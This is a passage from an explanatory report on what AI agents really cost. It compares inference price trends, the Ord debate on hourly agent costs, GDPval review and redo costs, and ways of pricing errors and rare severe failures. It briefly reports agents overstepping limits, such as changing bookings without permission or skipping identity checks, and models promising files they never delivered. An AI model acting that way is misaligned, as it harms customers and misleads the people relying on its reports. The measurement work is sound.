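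The tasks are easier to score than most research. On versions of four tasks that hid the scoring rule, two models' multipliers fell by about half, though with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. The experts could see the scoring rule, so the comparison put the models at a disadvantage. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the best experts first measured how much results varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a gain was due to chance.

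### Is the same score getting cheaper?

Gundlach and colleagues estimated how fast the cost of running a benchmark fell for models with the same score. They combined token counts from benchmark runs with archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025, and used only models on the cost-accuracy frontier at the time.

| Benchmark | Yearly fall in price | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 5.3 times | 2.4 to 11.5 |
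| OTIS Mock AIME (competition maths) | 11.7 times | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 4.7 times | 0.7 to 32.2 |

They summarise this as a fall by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, roughly in line with the halving times for cost-of-pass on competition maths. The software data, with only 13 price points, can't establish that prices fell, because a factor below 1 would mean they rose. The average also covers large differences between levels of ability. On GPQA Diamond, the price fell by a factor of 31 a year for the highest band of scores and 1.7 a year for the lowest.

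Some of the decline comes from competition and cheaper chips. To exclude these effects, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, which should sell at close to cost because any company can host them, and adjusted for falling hardware prices. The remaining decline was about threefold each year, which they attribute to better algorithms in a broad sense, including better training data. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) still uses this estimate but notes that it is much lower than other measures of efficiency progress.

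Recent prices have sometimes fallen much faster. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that every effort level of GPT-6 Astra was on the cost frontier of its Intelligence Index. Ten weeks later, GPT-6.2 Sol came out and matched Astra at about 15% of the cost. At that pace, prices would fall by a factor of more than 20,000 in a year (own arithmetic), so a single pair of models can't establish a trend. GPT-6.1 Sol had already come close, scoring two points lower at the same list prices (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026).

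Prices may not keep falling. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026) suggests that AI companies have been attracting users with low prices that won't last, and that pressure to show a profit before going public could raise them.

### Are the best results getting more expensive?

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the top-scoring model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year on the same three benchmarks, even as the price of a given score fell. Both trends can hold at once. If computing becomes 10 times cheaper but a new record takes 100 times as much of it, the record costs 10 times as much. On GPQA Diamond, scores rose only about half as fast when Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of the run constant.

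If the cost of setting capability records grows faster than the value of the work, those records are a poor guide to what users can afford. The philosopher Toby Ord raised this problem for time horizons in December 2025.

#### Ord's hourly costs

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord defines an agent's hourly cost as the cost of a task at its 50% time horizon, divided by the length of that horizon. If a model has a two-hour horizon and a two-hour task costs $20, its hourly cost is $10. If hourly costs stayed constant as horizons grew, longer tasks would cost more only because they are longer. Agents would eventually become more expensive than people if hourly costs kept rising.

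Ord took the figures from a METR chart that showed how each model's horizon grew with the amount it could spend on a task. If h(x) is the horizon with a spending limit of x, then

**Hourly cost = x / h(x)**

At first the horizon grows faster than the spending, so the hourly cost falls. Later the horizon grows more slowly than the spending, and the hourly cost rises. Ord calls the point where the hourly cost is lowest the sweet spot, where 1% more spending gives a 1% longer horizon. At what Ord calls the saturation point, the same gain takes 10% more spending, and the curve is nearly flat. Ord acknowledges that the choice of 10% is arbitrary. METR's headline horizons come from this flat part of the curve because METR lets its agents run until they stop improving.

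At their sweet spots, the models cost between $0.40 (Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and $40 an hour (o3), compared with $120 for a human software engineer. Costs rose further along the curves, to $13 an hour for Grok 4 where its plateau began and $350 an hour for o3 at its full horizon of an hour and a half. GPT-5 cost $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, so a horizon 2.7 times as long took about 25 times the budget per task (own arithmetic).

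Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs at both points. Ord calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially, and concludes that practical use of agents will fall further behind METR's trend. He also acknowledges that the chart covered few models, that he didn't plot hourly cost against release date or calculate a correlation, and that METR had estimated the costs of the newer OpenAI models from those of o1, an expensive older one. The last problem is serious because o3 and GPT-5 account for much of the upward trend.

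#### The reply

A reply published in 2026 used METR's records of individual runs and came to the opposite conclusion. It calculates a cost ratio, the agent's inference cost on a task divided by the cost of paying a person to do the same task. For each model, it uses the successful runs on tasks about 0.8 to 1.3 times as long as the model's 50% horizon. The median ratio for recent leading models was about 3%, and it showed no upward trend as horizons grew from minutes to hours.

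The reply also estimates an affordable time horizon, the longest task that an agent has at least a 50% chance of completing for less than a set share of the human cost. The calculation multiplies two probabilities, both of which depend on the length of the task:

**P(success within the cap) = P(success) × P(cost is under the cap, given success)**

Without a cap on computing spend, the horizon doubled about every three months from 2024 onwards. With spending capped at 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32 of the human cost, the doubling time was still 3.0 to 3.3 months. A tighter cap shortens the horizon somewhat at any given date but barely slows its growth. For an engineer at $120 an hour, the strictest cap allows $3.75 of computing per hour of human work (own arithmetic).

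#### Why the two methods diverge

Ord uses the spending limit that a horizon requires, while the reply uses what successful runs actually cost. Suppose an agent tries ten tasks that would each take a person an hour. It solves five of them, at costs of $1, $1, $2, $4 and $20, and on the other five it keeps going until it hits the limit. The same ten tasks give very different figures (own arithmetic):

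| Measure | Cost |
|---|---|
| Limit needed to solve half the tasks | $20.00 |
| Median cost of a successful run | $2.00 |
| Spending per solved task with a $20 limit | $25.60 |
| Spending per solved task with a $4 limit | $8.00 |

Ord's method gives $20 an hour, and the reply's method gives $2. A user would pay one or the other, depending on the limit.

The gap is wider still in METR's data, because METR estimates a horizon by fitting a curve to tasks of all lengths. GPT-5 solved some tasks of four hours or more, which lengthened its fitted horizon, though the horizon stayed much shorter than those tasks. The spending limit had to be high enough for the long tasks, and Ord's method divides that limit by the shorter horizon. GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29, but its horizon reached that range only with a limit of more than $10. The reply estimates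 that across models, Ord's method gives hourly costs 9 to 64 times as high as those of the median successful run.

Greenblatt (2026), in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, points out another problem with METR's curves. They show what an agent had finished when its budget ran out, but an agent told its limit in advance might have finished more. GPT-5 often didn't submit its answer until it had spent nearly all of its budget, so it appeared to need the full amount. Ord agreed that the curves don't show the best performance available at each price.

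Greenblatt also notes that an agent's bill may rise either because the task is bigger, and would take a person longer too, or because the agent uses more computing for each hour of human work. Only the second makes agents less competitive. AISI's data on the cheapest successful run for each task suggest that task size is the main reason. The tokens needed grew with human working time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1, so a task that would take a person eight times as long needed about four to eight times as many tokens (own arithmetic).

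AISI's rule of thumb in the same article conflicts with this description. Under that rule, a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens and a one-hour task takes millions, so a task 60 times as long uses roughly a thousand times as many tokens. At most one of the two descriptions can be right for typical runs. If the rule of thumb is right, longer tasks are much more expensive for each hour of human work.

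#### What the successful runs leave out

On tasks near a model's 50% horizon, about half the runs fail, and the user pays for those too. If failures cost as much as successes, the reply's 3% becomes 6% (own arithmetic). Including failures raised the median noticeably for o1-preview, o1 and o3, but there was still no upward trend.

The choice of tasks is harder to correct for. The two-hour tasks that a model solves are probably the easier and cheaper ones, so the 3% may not apply to two-hour tasks in general. Among successful runs, the cost ratio fell as tasks got longer, and a possible explanation, given in the reply itself, is that models solve only the cheapest long tasks. A median also gives little weight to the occasional very expensive run.

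These objections apply less to the results with a spending cap. A user who stops every run at 1/32 of the human cost can't lose more than that on a failure. If half the runs succeed, each success costs at most 1/16 of what a person would charge (own arithmetic). This assumes the user tries only tasks within the affordable horizon and recognises a success. The strictest caps also exclude some models, so the trend is based on fewer data points.

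Token prices are another source of error. For most models, METR's data give only the total number of tokens, so the reply multiplies that total by the average of the input and output prices. If most of the tokens are cached input, as in many agent runs, this overstates the agents' cost. The reply reports that the method worked reasonably well on a few tasks whose exact costs were known. An overestimate would mean that agents are even cheaper than the reply suggests.

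The reply has the better evidence on what a typical successful run costs, and Cunningham's observation that agents tend to be either cheap or incapable supports it. Ord's curves are still useful for estimating how much it costs to push a given model beyond what it does easily. The rising cost of benchmark records also supports part of Ord's concern. The questions on GPQA Diamond don't get longer from year to year, so a higher bill for the same questions means more spending relative to human labour. But the bill started very low. In the cost-of-pass experiments, an attempt by o1 cost about $0.25 and an expert's answer $58. If the model's cost grew 3 to 18 times a year, it would take roughly two to five years to reach the expert's (own arithmetic).

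Ord and the reply both leave out the cost of review and missed errors, and both rely on METR's scoring to decide which runs succeeded. For a two-hour task at $120 an hour, inference at 3% of the human cost comes to $7.20 (own arithmetic), much less than the $20 review in the earlier example. Even if inference stays at 3%, the full cost could be much higher, and longer tasks may well take longer to review.

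## How much does human review add to the bill?

The $20 review cost in the earlier examples was invented. The best-documented measurement comes from GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks. Patwardhan and colleagues recorded how long experts spent judging the models' work and how long a person takes to do the same work. The paper dates from October 2025 and its models are old, but its method of adding the cost of review and redone work to the inference cost applies to any model.

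### The tasks and the graders

GDPval has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including nursing, law, film editing and mechanical engineering. The occupations are in the nine largest sectors of the US economy and involve working mostly on a computer. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. Each task includes a request, usually some reference files, and the expert's finished work. In one, a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii has to turn a list of steps and a file of screenshots into a branded PDF guide to handling reservations.

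OpenAI published 220 of the tasks, and the cost figures come from these. Graders from the relevant occupation received the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work. They ranked the work and explained their choice in writing. Each model attempted each task three times and three experts graded each attempt, for a total of nearly 2,000 comparisons per model (220 × 3 × 3). The win rate is the share of comparisons in which the model's work ranked above the human expert's.

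A person takes 404 minutes on average to do one of the 220 tasks, which costs $361 at the median wage for the occupation. Judging a model's version takes 109 minutes and costs $86. The experts estimated the 404 minutes themselves, and other professionals checked their estimates. Software measured the 109 minutes by timing the graders, counting only the first time each grader saw a task.

### From 474 times cheaper to 1.18 times

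Suppose an expert gives a task to a model, reviews the result, and does the whole task by hand if the result isn't good enough. Let A be the inference cost, V the review cost, H the cost of a person doing the task and w the win rate. The user always pays for the attempt and the review, and pays for the person with probability 1 − w:

**Cost with one try = A + V + (1 − w) × H**

This is the full-cost formula with a complete redo as the repair, a reviewer who makes no mistakes and no charge for waiting.

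The expert can also ask for another version before giving up. With a limit of n tries, the expected number is the series from cost-of-pass, cut off after n terms:

1 + (1 − w) + … + (1 − w)^(n−1) = [1 − (1 − w)^n] / w

The person does the task only if all n tries fail, so

**Cost with up to n tries = (A + V) × [1 − (1 − w)^n] / w + (1 − w)^n × H**

As n grows, this approaches (A + V) / w, which is the cost-of-pass with a review added to every attempt.

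GPT-5's inference cost about 76 cents per task. With a win rate of 39%, one try costs $0.76 + $86 + 0.61 × $361 = $307, and retrying until the expert is satisfied costs $86.76 / 0.39 = $222 (own arithmetic). Patwardhan and colleagues express the results as savings relative to an expert working alone, so a figure below 1 means that using the model costs more or takes longer:

| Model | Win rate | Cost saving, inference only | Cost saving, one try | Cost saving, repeated tries | Time saving, one try | Time saving, repeated tries |
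|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 5,172× | 0.90× | 0.53× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1,265× | 1.06× | 1.22× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 480× | 1.13× | 1.47× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 474× | 1.18× | 1.63× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

GPT-4o is by far the cheapest of the four models to run, but it is the most expensive to use because the expert rejects seven of its eight drafts. Trying it once raises the average cost of a task from $361 to about $402, and retrying until a draft is good enough raises it to about $689 (own arithmetic).

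Patwardhan and colleagues calculated these savings with formulas, using working times, grading times and win rates that they measured separately. They did not watch experts work this way.

### The break-even win rate and the ceiling

Let V be the cost of reviewing the model's output, H the cost of a person doing the task, and w the model's win rate. Ignoring inference costs, trying the model once and having a person redo the failures saves money only if V + (1 − w) × H is less than H, or w > V / H. With GDPval's averages, the break-even win rate is 86 / 361 = 24% for money and 109 / 404 = 27% for working time (own arithmetic).

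If the win rate stays the same, the same threshold applies to every later try, as in Sturm and colleagues' model. Retrying therefore increases the savings with the three models that have win rates above 24% and increases the loss with GPT-4o.

Review also limits what any model can save. Even if a model were free and always won, review would still cost $86 per task, so the work could become at most 361 / 86 = 4.2 times cheaper and 404 / 109 = 3.7 times faster (own arithmetic). To save more, the user has to review faster, review less or skip review.

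Token prices hardly matter at these rates. If GPT-5 had been free, one try would have cost $306 instead of $307. Raising the win rate by one percentage point saves $3.61, nearly five times the cost of GPT-5's inference (own arithmetic).

### The same formula with win rates from 2026

Win rates rose quickly after the paper's first version. By the time of the ICLR conference in 2026, Patwardhan and colleagues reported that the best model won or tied in about 74% of comparisons. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) gave rates of up to 84.9%. The table below puts these rates into the formulas with the review time unchanged and inference left out (own arithmetic):

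| Model | Wins or ties | Cost with one try | Saving | Cost with unlimited tries | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | $141 | 2.6× | $101 | 3.6× |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% | $147 | 2.4× | $104 | 3.5× |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% | $157 | 2.3× | $107 | 3.4× |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% | $204 | 1.8× | $128 | 2.8× |

The win rate depends on whether ties count, and Epoch AI, a research group, republishes leaderboard data with both versions. The cost table in the 2025 paper almost certainly includes ties, although the paper defines the win rate in its cost formula as the share of comparisons in which the model's work was better. The table lists 39.0% for GPT-5, and CoinGeek, a news site, reported at the time that GPT-5 won or drew in 38.8% of tasks. If the table does include ties, the old and new savings are comparable.

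Inference for a long office task can cost several dollars or more with current models, so it is no longer quite negligible. But even $10 per task would only raise GPT-5.5's cost from $141 to $151.

Review made up 28% of the cost of one try with GPT-5, and most of the rest went to redoing work. With GPT-5.5, review makes up 61%. Raising the win rate to 100% would save another $55 per task, while halving the review time would save $43 (own arithmetic).

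OpenAI gave no new win rate when it released its next two flagship models. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) lists Elo ratings on a related benchmark, GDPval-AA, but these can't be used in the formula. They suggest the win rate has risen further, because GPT-5.6 Sol's 254-point lead over GPT-5.5 would mean winning about 81% of direct comparisons on the usual Elo scale (own arithmetic). The announcement of GPT-6 Astra included no GDPval score, as EconoTimes (2026) noted. The missing scores make little difference to the cost of reviewed work, because GPT-5.5's win rate was already fairly close to the ceiling.

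If better drafts save experts money, businesses should use models more where the drafts have improved most. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) reports that the share of requests going to frontier models tended to grow faster in departments where GPT-5.6 gained more on GDPval. The correlation across 19 departments was 0.34, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026). With so few departments, this correlation could easily be due to chance (own arithmetic), and usage doesn't show whether anyone saved money.

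### How much depends on the assumptions?

The next table changes one assumption at a time and recalculates the saving from one try, again without inference. The last column is the most that a perfect model could save (all own arithmetic):

| Assumption | GPT-5 | GPT-5.5 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the paper | 1.18× | 2.57× | 4.2× |
| Review costs half as much | 1.37× | 3.70× | 8.4× |
| Review costs twice as much | 0.92× | 1.59× | 2.1× |
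| Fixing a rejected draft costs half as much as starting again | 1.84× | 3.19× | 4.2× |
| Human work gets the same $86 review | 1.25× | 2.91× | 5.2× |
| The person is 20% faster than reported | 1.10× | 2.23× | 3.4× |
| Briefing the model takes an extra half-hour ($27) | 1.08× | 2.16× | 3.2× |

GPT-5's saving was small enough for a single change to eliminate it. GPT-5.5 saves money in every row, but how much depends heavily on the review cost.

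#### Is grading the same as reviewing?

The 109-minute figure is probably too high for reviewing a draft at work, because it comes from grading a benchmark. The graders had to learn an unfamiliar task, read its reference files, compare at least two pieces of work and write a justification. Someone who reviews a draft for their own task already knows the background and has only one version to read. Patwardhan and colleagues also expect reviews to get faster as the professional gets used to the task.

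The graders, however, only had to decide which version was better. A lawyer or accountant who will sign the work has to find its errors, perhaps by tracing every figure back to its source, and that can take much longer. The graders could also check the model's answer against the human version, which a reviewer at work won't have.

The effect of better models on review time is just as unclear. A cleaner draft has fewer faults to note, but the remaining ones may be harder to find. Keeping the time at 109 minutes for GPT-5.5 is a convenient but untested assumption, since the paper timed graders reviewing work by models from 2025 and earlier.

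Graders' preferences also don't reliably show whether work is usable. A grader may prefer a good-looking report with a wrong number, and Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the original tests, did especially well on layout and appearance. Experts often disagreed on the ranking, so a real reviewer would sometimes reject good drafts. If the reviewer rejected one in ten of GPT-5.5's good drafts, the cost of one try would rise from $141 to $171 (own arithmetic). Patwardhan and colleagues note that their analysis also leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes.

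#### Does a rejected draft have to be redone?

Charging $361 for every rejected draft is probably too much. A draft can lose to an experienced professional's work and still be useful. When other experts rated GPT-5's losing submissions, they most often called them "acceptable but subpar". GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors, which are often quick to fix. Even when a draft is useless, the reviewer has already become familiar with the request and the files, so doing the task afterwards should take less than the full 404 minutes.

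Cheaper repairs matter most for weak models. If fixing a rejected draft cost half as much as starting again, GPT-4o would go from 11% more expensive than a person to about a third cheaper. Trying a model once would save money even at a win rate of zero, if repairs always cost less than 76% of a full redo (own arithmetic). Repairs aren't cheaper when a draft misreads the request, because little of it can be kept. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 often promised a file and didn't deliver it, which leaves nothing to repair.

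Lighter repairs don't change the ceiling. A perfect model needs no repairs, and the expert still spends 109 minutes finding that out.

#### Does the win rate stay the same on every try?

The savings in the repeated-tries column are based on GPT-5 having a 39% chance of success on each new draft, however many the expert has already rejected. Patwardhan and colleagues say this is too pessimistic, because a professional would adjust the instructions after seeing what went wrong and would review the second draft faster. If the second review took half as long, a second try would be worth paying for at any win rate above 12% (own arithmetic).

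But they also use one average win rate for all tasks, which is too generous. Suppose GPT-5's win rate were 68% on half of the tasks and 10% on the other half, which still averages 39%. One try would save as much as before. Retrying until a draft was good enough would cost about $498 per task, more than the $361 for the person, because each task in the hard half would need ten drafts on average. Stopping after two tries would cut the cost by a factor of 1.19, about the same as one try (own arithmetic). The real distribution is surely less extreme, but win rates did differ a lot between sectors and occupations. The success rate in the *Precise but Uncoupled* mathematics runs also fell after the first attempt.

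Unlimited retries would also be an odd way to work. Even if its success rate stayed at 39%, GPT-5 would fail four times in a row on about one task in seven. By then the expert would have spent 436 minutes reading bad drafts, which is longer than doing the task would take (own arithmetic). The 1.63 figure is best read as an upper estimate for GPT-5, unless the expert's feedback considerably improves later drafts.

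Task length causes a similar problem for the one-try figure. Models won most often on tasks of under two hours and less often as tasks got longer, so the tasks that people have to redo tend to be the more expensive ones. For example, suppose half of the tasks cost $100 and GPT-5 wins 50% of them, while the other half cost $622 and it wins 28%. The averages are still $361 and 39%, but the saving falls from 1.18 times to 1.08 (own arithmetic). The paper's averages describe someone who delegates everything, and a user could save more by giving the model only the kinds of task it usually gets right.

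#### What does the person really cost?

Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that they include no cost for reviewing human work, although a supervisor would normally review many of these tasks, and that they don't account for unusable human work. Adding the same $86 review to all human work, including redone tasks, lowers the break-even win rate from 24% to 19% (own arithmetic). The second figure is the fairer comparison wherever a second person already checks everything. For a professional who works unsupervised, using the model adds the cost of review.

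According to the paper, the median pay it uses understates the market price of experts with 14 years' experience. It also excludes benefits and office costs. Using higher wages would have almost no effect on the savings if the same kind of person does the task and reviews the draft, because both costs would rise by the same proportion. The effect is larger when the reviewer is paid more than the person who used to do the task. For example, if a law firm partner has to review what a junior lawyer used to write, at twice the junior's hourly rate, the break-even win rate doubles to 48% (own arithmetic).

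The 404 minutes is less certain than the 109 because it is a human estimate, while software recorded the 109. The paper also gives different averages for the same 220 tasks, 9.5 hours and $398, which would raise the ceiling slightly to 4.6 times (own arithmetic). A few very long tasks raise those averages. The median task takes 5 hours and is worth $175, so for most tasks a full $86 review would take up a much larger share of the value. Small tasks presumably need shorter reviews, but the published averages don't show how much shorter.

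#### Who writes the instructions?

GDPval's requests contain everything needed to do the task, and graders rated 89% of them as well specified. At work, finding out what a client or manager wants can be a large part of the job. To test how well a model does this, Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find data in the files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse on the shorter requests and had particular trouble working out the missing context.

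A user can either spend time writing a full brief or accept a lower win rate. A human colleague needs instructions too, so only the time beyond that adds to the model's cost. At the average wage for these tasks, one extra hour of briefing would have used up the $54 saving from GPT-5. GPT-5.5 saves about $220, enough to pay for roughly four extra hours (own arithmetic), but only if the brief is good enough to keep the win rate at 84.9%.

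## How should errors be priced, including rare and severe ones?

GDPval's savings leave out catastrophic mistakes, and most of the examples so far have used an invented price of error. Zellinger and Thomson suggest how users can set that price and choose a model with it. Their 2025 framework adds up what a query costs the user:

**Expected cost per query = inference cost + price of delay × minutes of waiting + price of error × chance of a wrong answer + price of abstention × chance of no answer**

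An abstention is a query that the system declines to answer, for example by passing it to a person. Each user sets their own prices, so the best model for an online shop may be a poor choice for a hospital.

### Comparing two models

A more accurate model is worth its extra cost if the user values the errors it avoids at more than the extra money and time. The two models cost the same at this price of error:

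**Break-even price of error = (extra inference cost + price of delay × extra minutes) / reduction in error rate**

Suppose one model is wrong 35% of the time, and another is wrong 10% of the time but costs 5 cents more and takes two minutes longer per task. If waiting is free, the second model is the better choice once an error costs more than $0.05 / 0.25 = $0.20. If waiting costs $10 a minute, the delay adds $20 to the extra 5 cents for computing, and the break-even cost of an error rises to $20.05 / 0.25 ≈ $80 (own arithmetic).

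Cost-of-pass, which divides cost by accuracy, also includes a price of error implicitly. Zellinger and Thomson note that this division is mathematically similar to using their formula with one fixed price of error for every user. Cost-of-pass can therefore favour a cheap, error-prone model even when errors are expensive.

### What the 2025 experiments found

Zellinger and Thomson tested three reasoning models and three models without built-in reasoning on 500 of the hardest questions in MATH, a set of competition problems. The reasoning models made far fewer errors, but they cost 10 to 100 times as much per question and took up to 10 times as long.

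The paper gives conflicting figures for the price of error at which the reasoning models become worth using. If delay costs nothing, the break-even price is $0.01 in the abstract but $0.20 in the results section, which averages over the models of each type. If delay costs $10 a minute, it is $10 in the introduction and $100 in the results section. Both sets of figures lead to much the same conclusion. If a person needs five minutes to redo a question, an error costs more than $0.20 at any wage above $2.40 an hour (own arithmetic). A delay price of $10 a minute corresponds to a wage of $600 an hour, and few people who earn that much would consider $100 a high price for an error.

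These thresholds are out of date because newer models solve nearly all competition questions of this kind and have different prices. The method still applies to any pair of models.

#### Trying a small model first

A cascade sends each question to a small model, which answers it and estimates the chance that its answer is right. If the estimate is below a threshold, the question goes to a large model. This saves money on easy questions, but the cascade still returns some of the small model's wrong answers.

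Let e₁ and e₂ be the error rates of the small and large models, and h the share of questions handed over. Then

**Cascade's error rate = (1 − h) × e₁ + h × e₂ + Cov(handed over, large model wrong) − Cov(handed over, small model wrong)**

The first two terms give the error rate if the cascade handed over questions at random. The covariances measure how much more often each model is wrong on the questions handed over than it would be if they were chosen at random. The last covariance matters most, because it is large when the small model can detect its own wrong answers.

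Suppose the small model is wrong 40% of the time and the large one 10%, and the cascade hands over half the questions to the large model. If it chose them at random, the error rate would be 25%. If the half it hands over contains 80% of the small model's errors, the last covariance is 32% − (50% × 40%) = 12 percentage points, and the error rate falls to 13%, still three points higher than using the large model for everything. If the cascade saves 2 cents a question compared with using only the large model, it is worthwhile only if an error costs less than about 67 cents (own arithmetic, assuming the large model's errors are unrelated to which questions are handed over).

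The experiments gave similar results. When waiting cost nothing, the large model alone generally beat the cascades once an error cost more than 10 cents. Because the large model was slow, that threshold rose to $10 when waiting cost 50 cents a minute, and to $1,000 when waiting cost $10 a minute.

The cascade with Llama 3.1 405B as its first model did much better. It was the better choice in most scenarios, including some with a price of error of $10,000. On its own, Llama 3.1 405B was worse than the smaller Llama 3.3 70B, but it was better at detecting its own errors. The result needs confirming. At $10,000 an error, one more mistake in the 250 test questions would add $40 to the average cost per question (own arithmetic), so one or two questions could have reversed the result. Llama 3.1 405B also graded all the answers, which may have made it look better at detecting its own errors than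 it is. Zellinger and Thomson think this effect is small, because the grader could see the reference answers.

#### When should a system abstain?

A system should abstain when its chance of error times the cost of an error exceeds the cost of abstaining. If a person charges $100 to take over and an error costs $1,000, the system should abstain whenever its chance of error is above 10% (own arithmetic, assuming the person is always right).

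The difficulty is estimating that chance. In the doctoral thesis *White Elephants and Cash Cows*, Zellinger (2026) uses the length of a model's reasoning as a warning sign, because long reasoning more often ends in a wrong answer. Handing the questions with long reasoning to a person raised accuracy on the rest to over 99% for Qwen3 235B and to 97% for DeepSeek R1, but did not improve it for OpenAI's o3.

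Another approach is to ask the agent how confident it is. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) tested this with 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Recent models' stated confidence matches their actual success rate better than earlier models' did, but that doesn't necessarily help with deciding when to abstain. If an agent reports 70% confidence on every task and succeeds on 70% of them, the two rates match perfectly, but its confidence doesn't show which tasks to hand over. On GAIA, a benchmark of research and file-handling tasks, newer models were not noticeably better at separating their successes from their failures, and some of the latest were worse.

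### Estimating a price from lawsuits

To show how a business might set its price of error, Zellinger and Thomson work through an example for medical diagnosis. They multiply the average cost of a malpractice lawsuit by the chance that a diagnostic error leads to one, which they calculate with Bayes' theorem:

**Price of error = cost of a lawsuit × P(error, given a lawsuit) × P(lawsuit) / P(error)**

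- A lawsuit costs about $500,000, based on a mean payout of $485,348.
- Two thirds of lawsuits follow a genuine medical error.
- A doctor has a 7.4% chance of a malpractice claim each year, or one every 13.5 years. At three diagnoses an hour, that is about one claim per 100,000 diagnoses.
- About one diagnosis in 100 is wrong. This figure is a guess based on an estimate that one adult in 20 experiences a diagnostic error each year.

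The result is $500,000 × (2/3) × (1/100,000) / (1/100) = $333. The paper introduces this estimate as "about $1,000" and elsewhere gives a range of $100 to $1,000. The inputs are rough enough to allow this spread. If one diagnosis in 300 were wrong instead of one in 100, the result would be $1,000 (own arithmetic).

A bigger problem is that the formula uses lawsuits to measure harm. With these inputs, only one error in 1,500 leads to a lawsuit (own arithmetic), and the formula assigns no cost to the other 1,499. Many of them may be harmless, but some patients become seriously ill and never sue. If one error in 100 did harm that a patient would pay $100,000 to avoid, the average harm would be $1,000 per error even if nobody sued (own arithmetic). The estimate also leaves out legal fees and lost reputation, and it counts every claim as if it ended in a payout.

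Lawsuits can still be a reasonable guide to a hospital's own financial exposure. But the lawsuit rates are for errors by human doctors, and patients may sue more or less often when a machine makes the error. The $333 is also an average over 1,499 errors that cost nothing and one that costs $500,000. Budgeting $333 per error is right on average, but the hospital still has to be able to pay the $500,000.

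### Errors that differ in severity

Using a single price for all errors assigns the same cost to a formatting mistake and a dangerous diagnosis. Patwardhan and colleagues had experts rate the GPT-5 submissions that had lost to human work on GDPval. The experts called about 3% of them catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as insulting a customer, recommending fraud or giving the wrong diagnosis. Another 26% or so were unfit for use but not dangerous. The experts preferred the model's work after all in 23% of cases, and the remaining 48% or so were usable but weaker than the human version.

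GPT-5 lost 61% of its comparisons, so about 1.8% of all its submissions were catastrophic. Trying the model once and redoing its failures saves $54 a task. If reviewers caught none of the catastrophic errors, an average loss of about $3,000 per error would cancel that saving. If they caught nine in ten, the average loss per missed error would have to be about $30,000 to cancel it (own arithmetic).

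Whether $3,000 is a lot depends on the job. Apologizing to an insulted customer may cost less, while bad advice that leads to an injury could cost hundreds of times as much. GDPval puts both in one category and gives neither a dollar value. The ratings cover only the model's work, so we can't tell from them whether it makes catastrophic mistakes more often than an experienced professional.

With newer models, such losses could be larger before they cancelled the savings. If 3% of GPT-5.5's failures were also catastrophic, about 0.45% of its submissions would be catastrophic. At a saving of $220 a task, the break-even loss would be about $49,000 per catastrophic failure if no errors were caught (own arithmetic). The 3% share is an assumption, because a model that fails less often may fail in different ways.

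#### Scoring severity without dollars

Rabanser and colleagues build severity into a safety score for agents. A language model reads the record of each run and looks for broken rules, such as changing a booking without permission, skipping an identity check or charging the wrong amount. It rates each violation as low, medium or high, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and the worst violation in a task counts:

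**Safety score = 1 − share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations**

In simulated airline customer service, the latest models broke rules much less often than older ones, and serious violations were rare. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common problem.

The weights make a severe violation only four times as bad as a minor one, but real costs can differ far more. Suppose agent A commits a minor violation in 8% of its tasks and agent B commits a severe one in 2%. Both score 0.98. If a minor violation costs $10 and a severe one $100,000, A's violations cost 80 cents per task and B's cost $2,000 (own arithmetic). Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging it with other qualities would hide rare disasters. They recommend making safety a separate requirement that an agent has to meet.

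### Why benchmarks miss rare errors

A benchmark with a few hundred tasks can measure an error that occurs in one run out of ten, but it will usually miss one that occurs in one run out of 10,000. Suppose a severe error has probability q in each run and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing none in n runs is (1 − q)^n, which is close to e^(−qn) when q is small. At q = 3/n, this is e^(−3), or about 5%. A clean test therefore rules out rates above 3/n with 95% confidence, but no lower ones:

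| Runs without a severe error | Highest rate not ruled out | Possible loss per task at $100,000 an error |
|---|---|---|
| 91 (AA-Briefcase's tasks, run once) | 3.3% | $3,300 |
| 220 (GDPval's public tasks) | 1.4% | $1,400 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | $100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | $10 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | $1 |

A perfect record on 91 tasks does not rule out severe errors that cost far more than the work is worth. If one severe error occurs in n tasks, the 95% upper limit on the severe-error rate rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n. All the arithmetic here is my own.

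Longer tests quickly become expensive. Showing that the rate of severe errors is below one in 10,000 takes 30,000 runs without a severe error. Those runs would cost about $530,000 at the $17.79 per task that Claude Opus 5 cost on AA-Briefcase in July 2026. Checking each result for severe errors would add about $2.6 million at GDPval's $86 per review (own arithmetic). A new version of the model may behave differently, so the test would have to be repeated.

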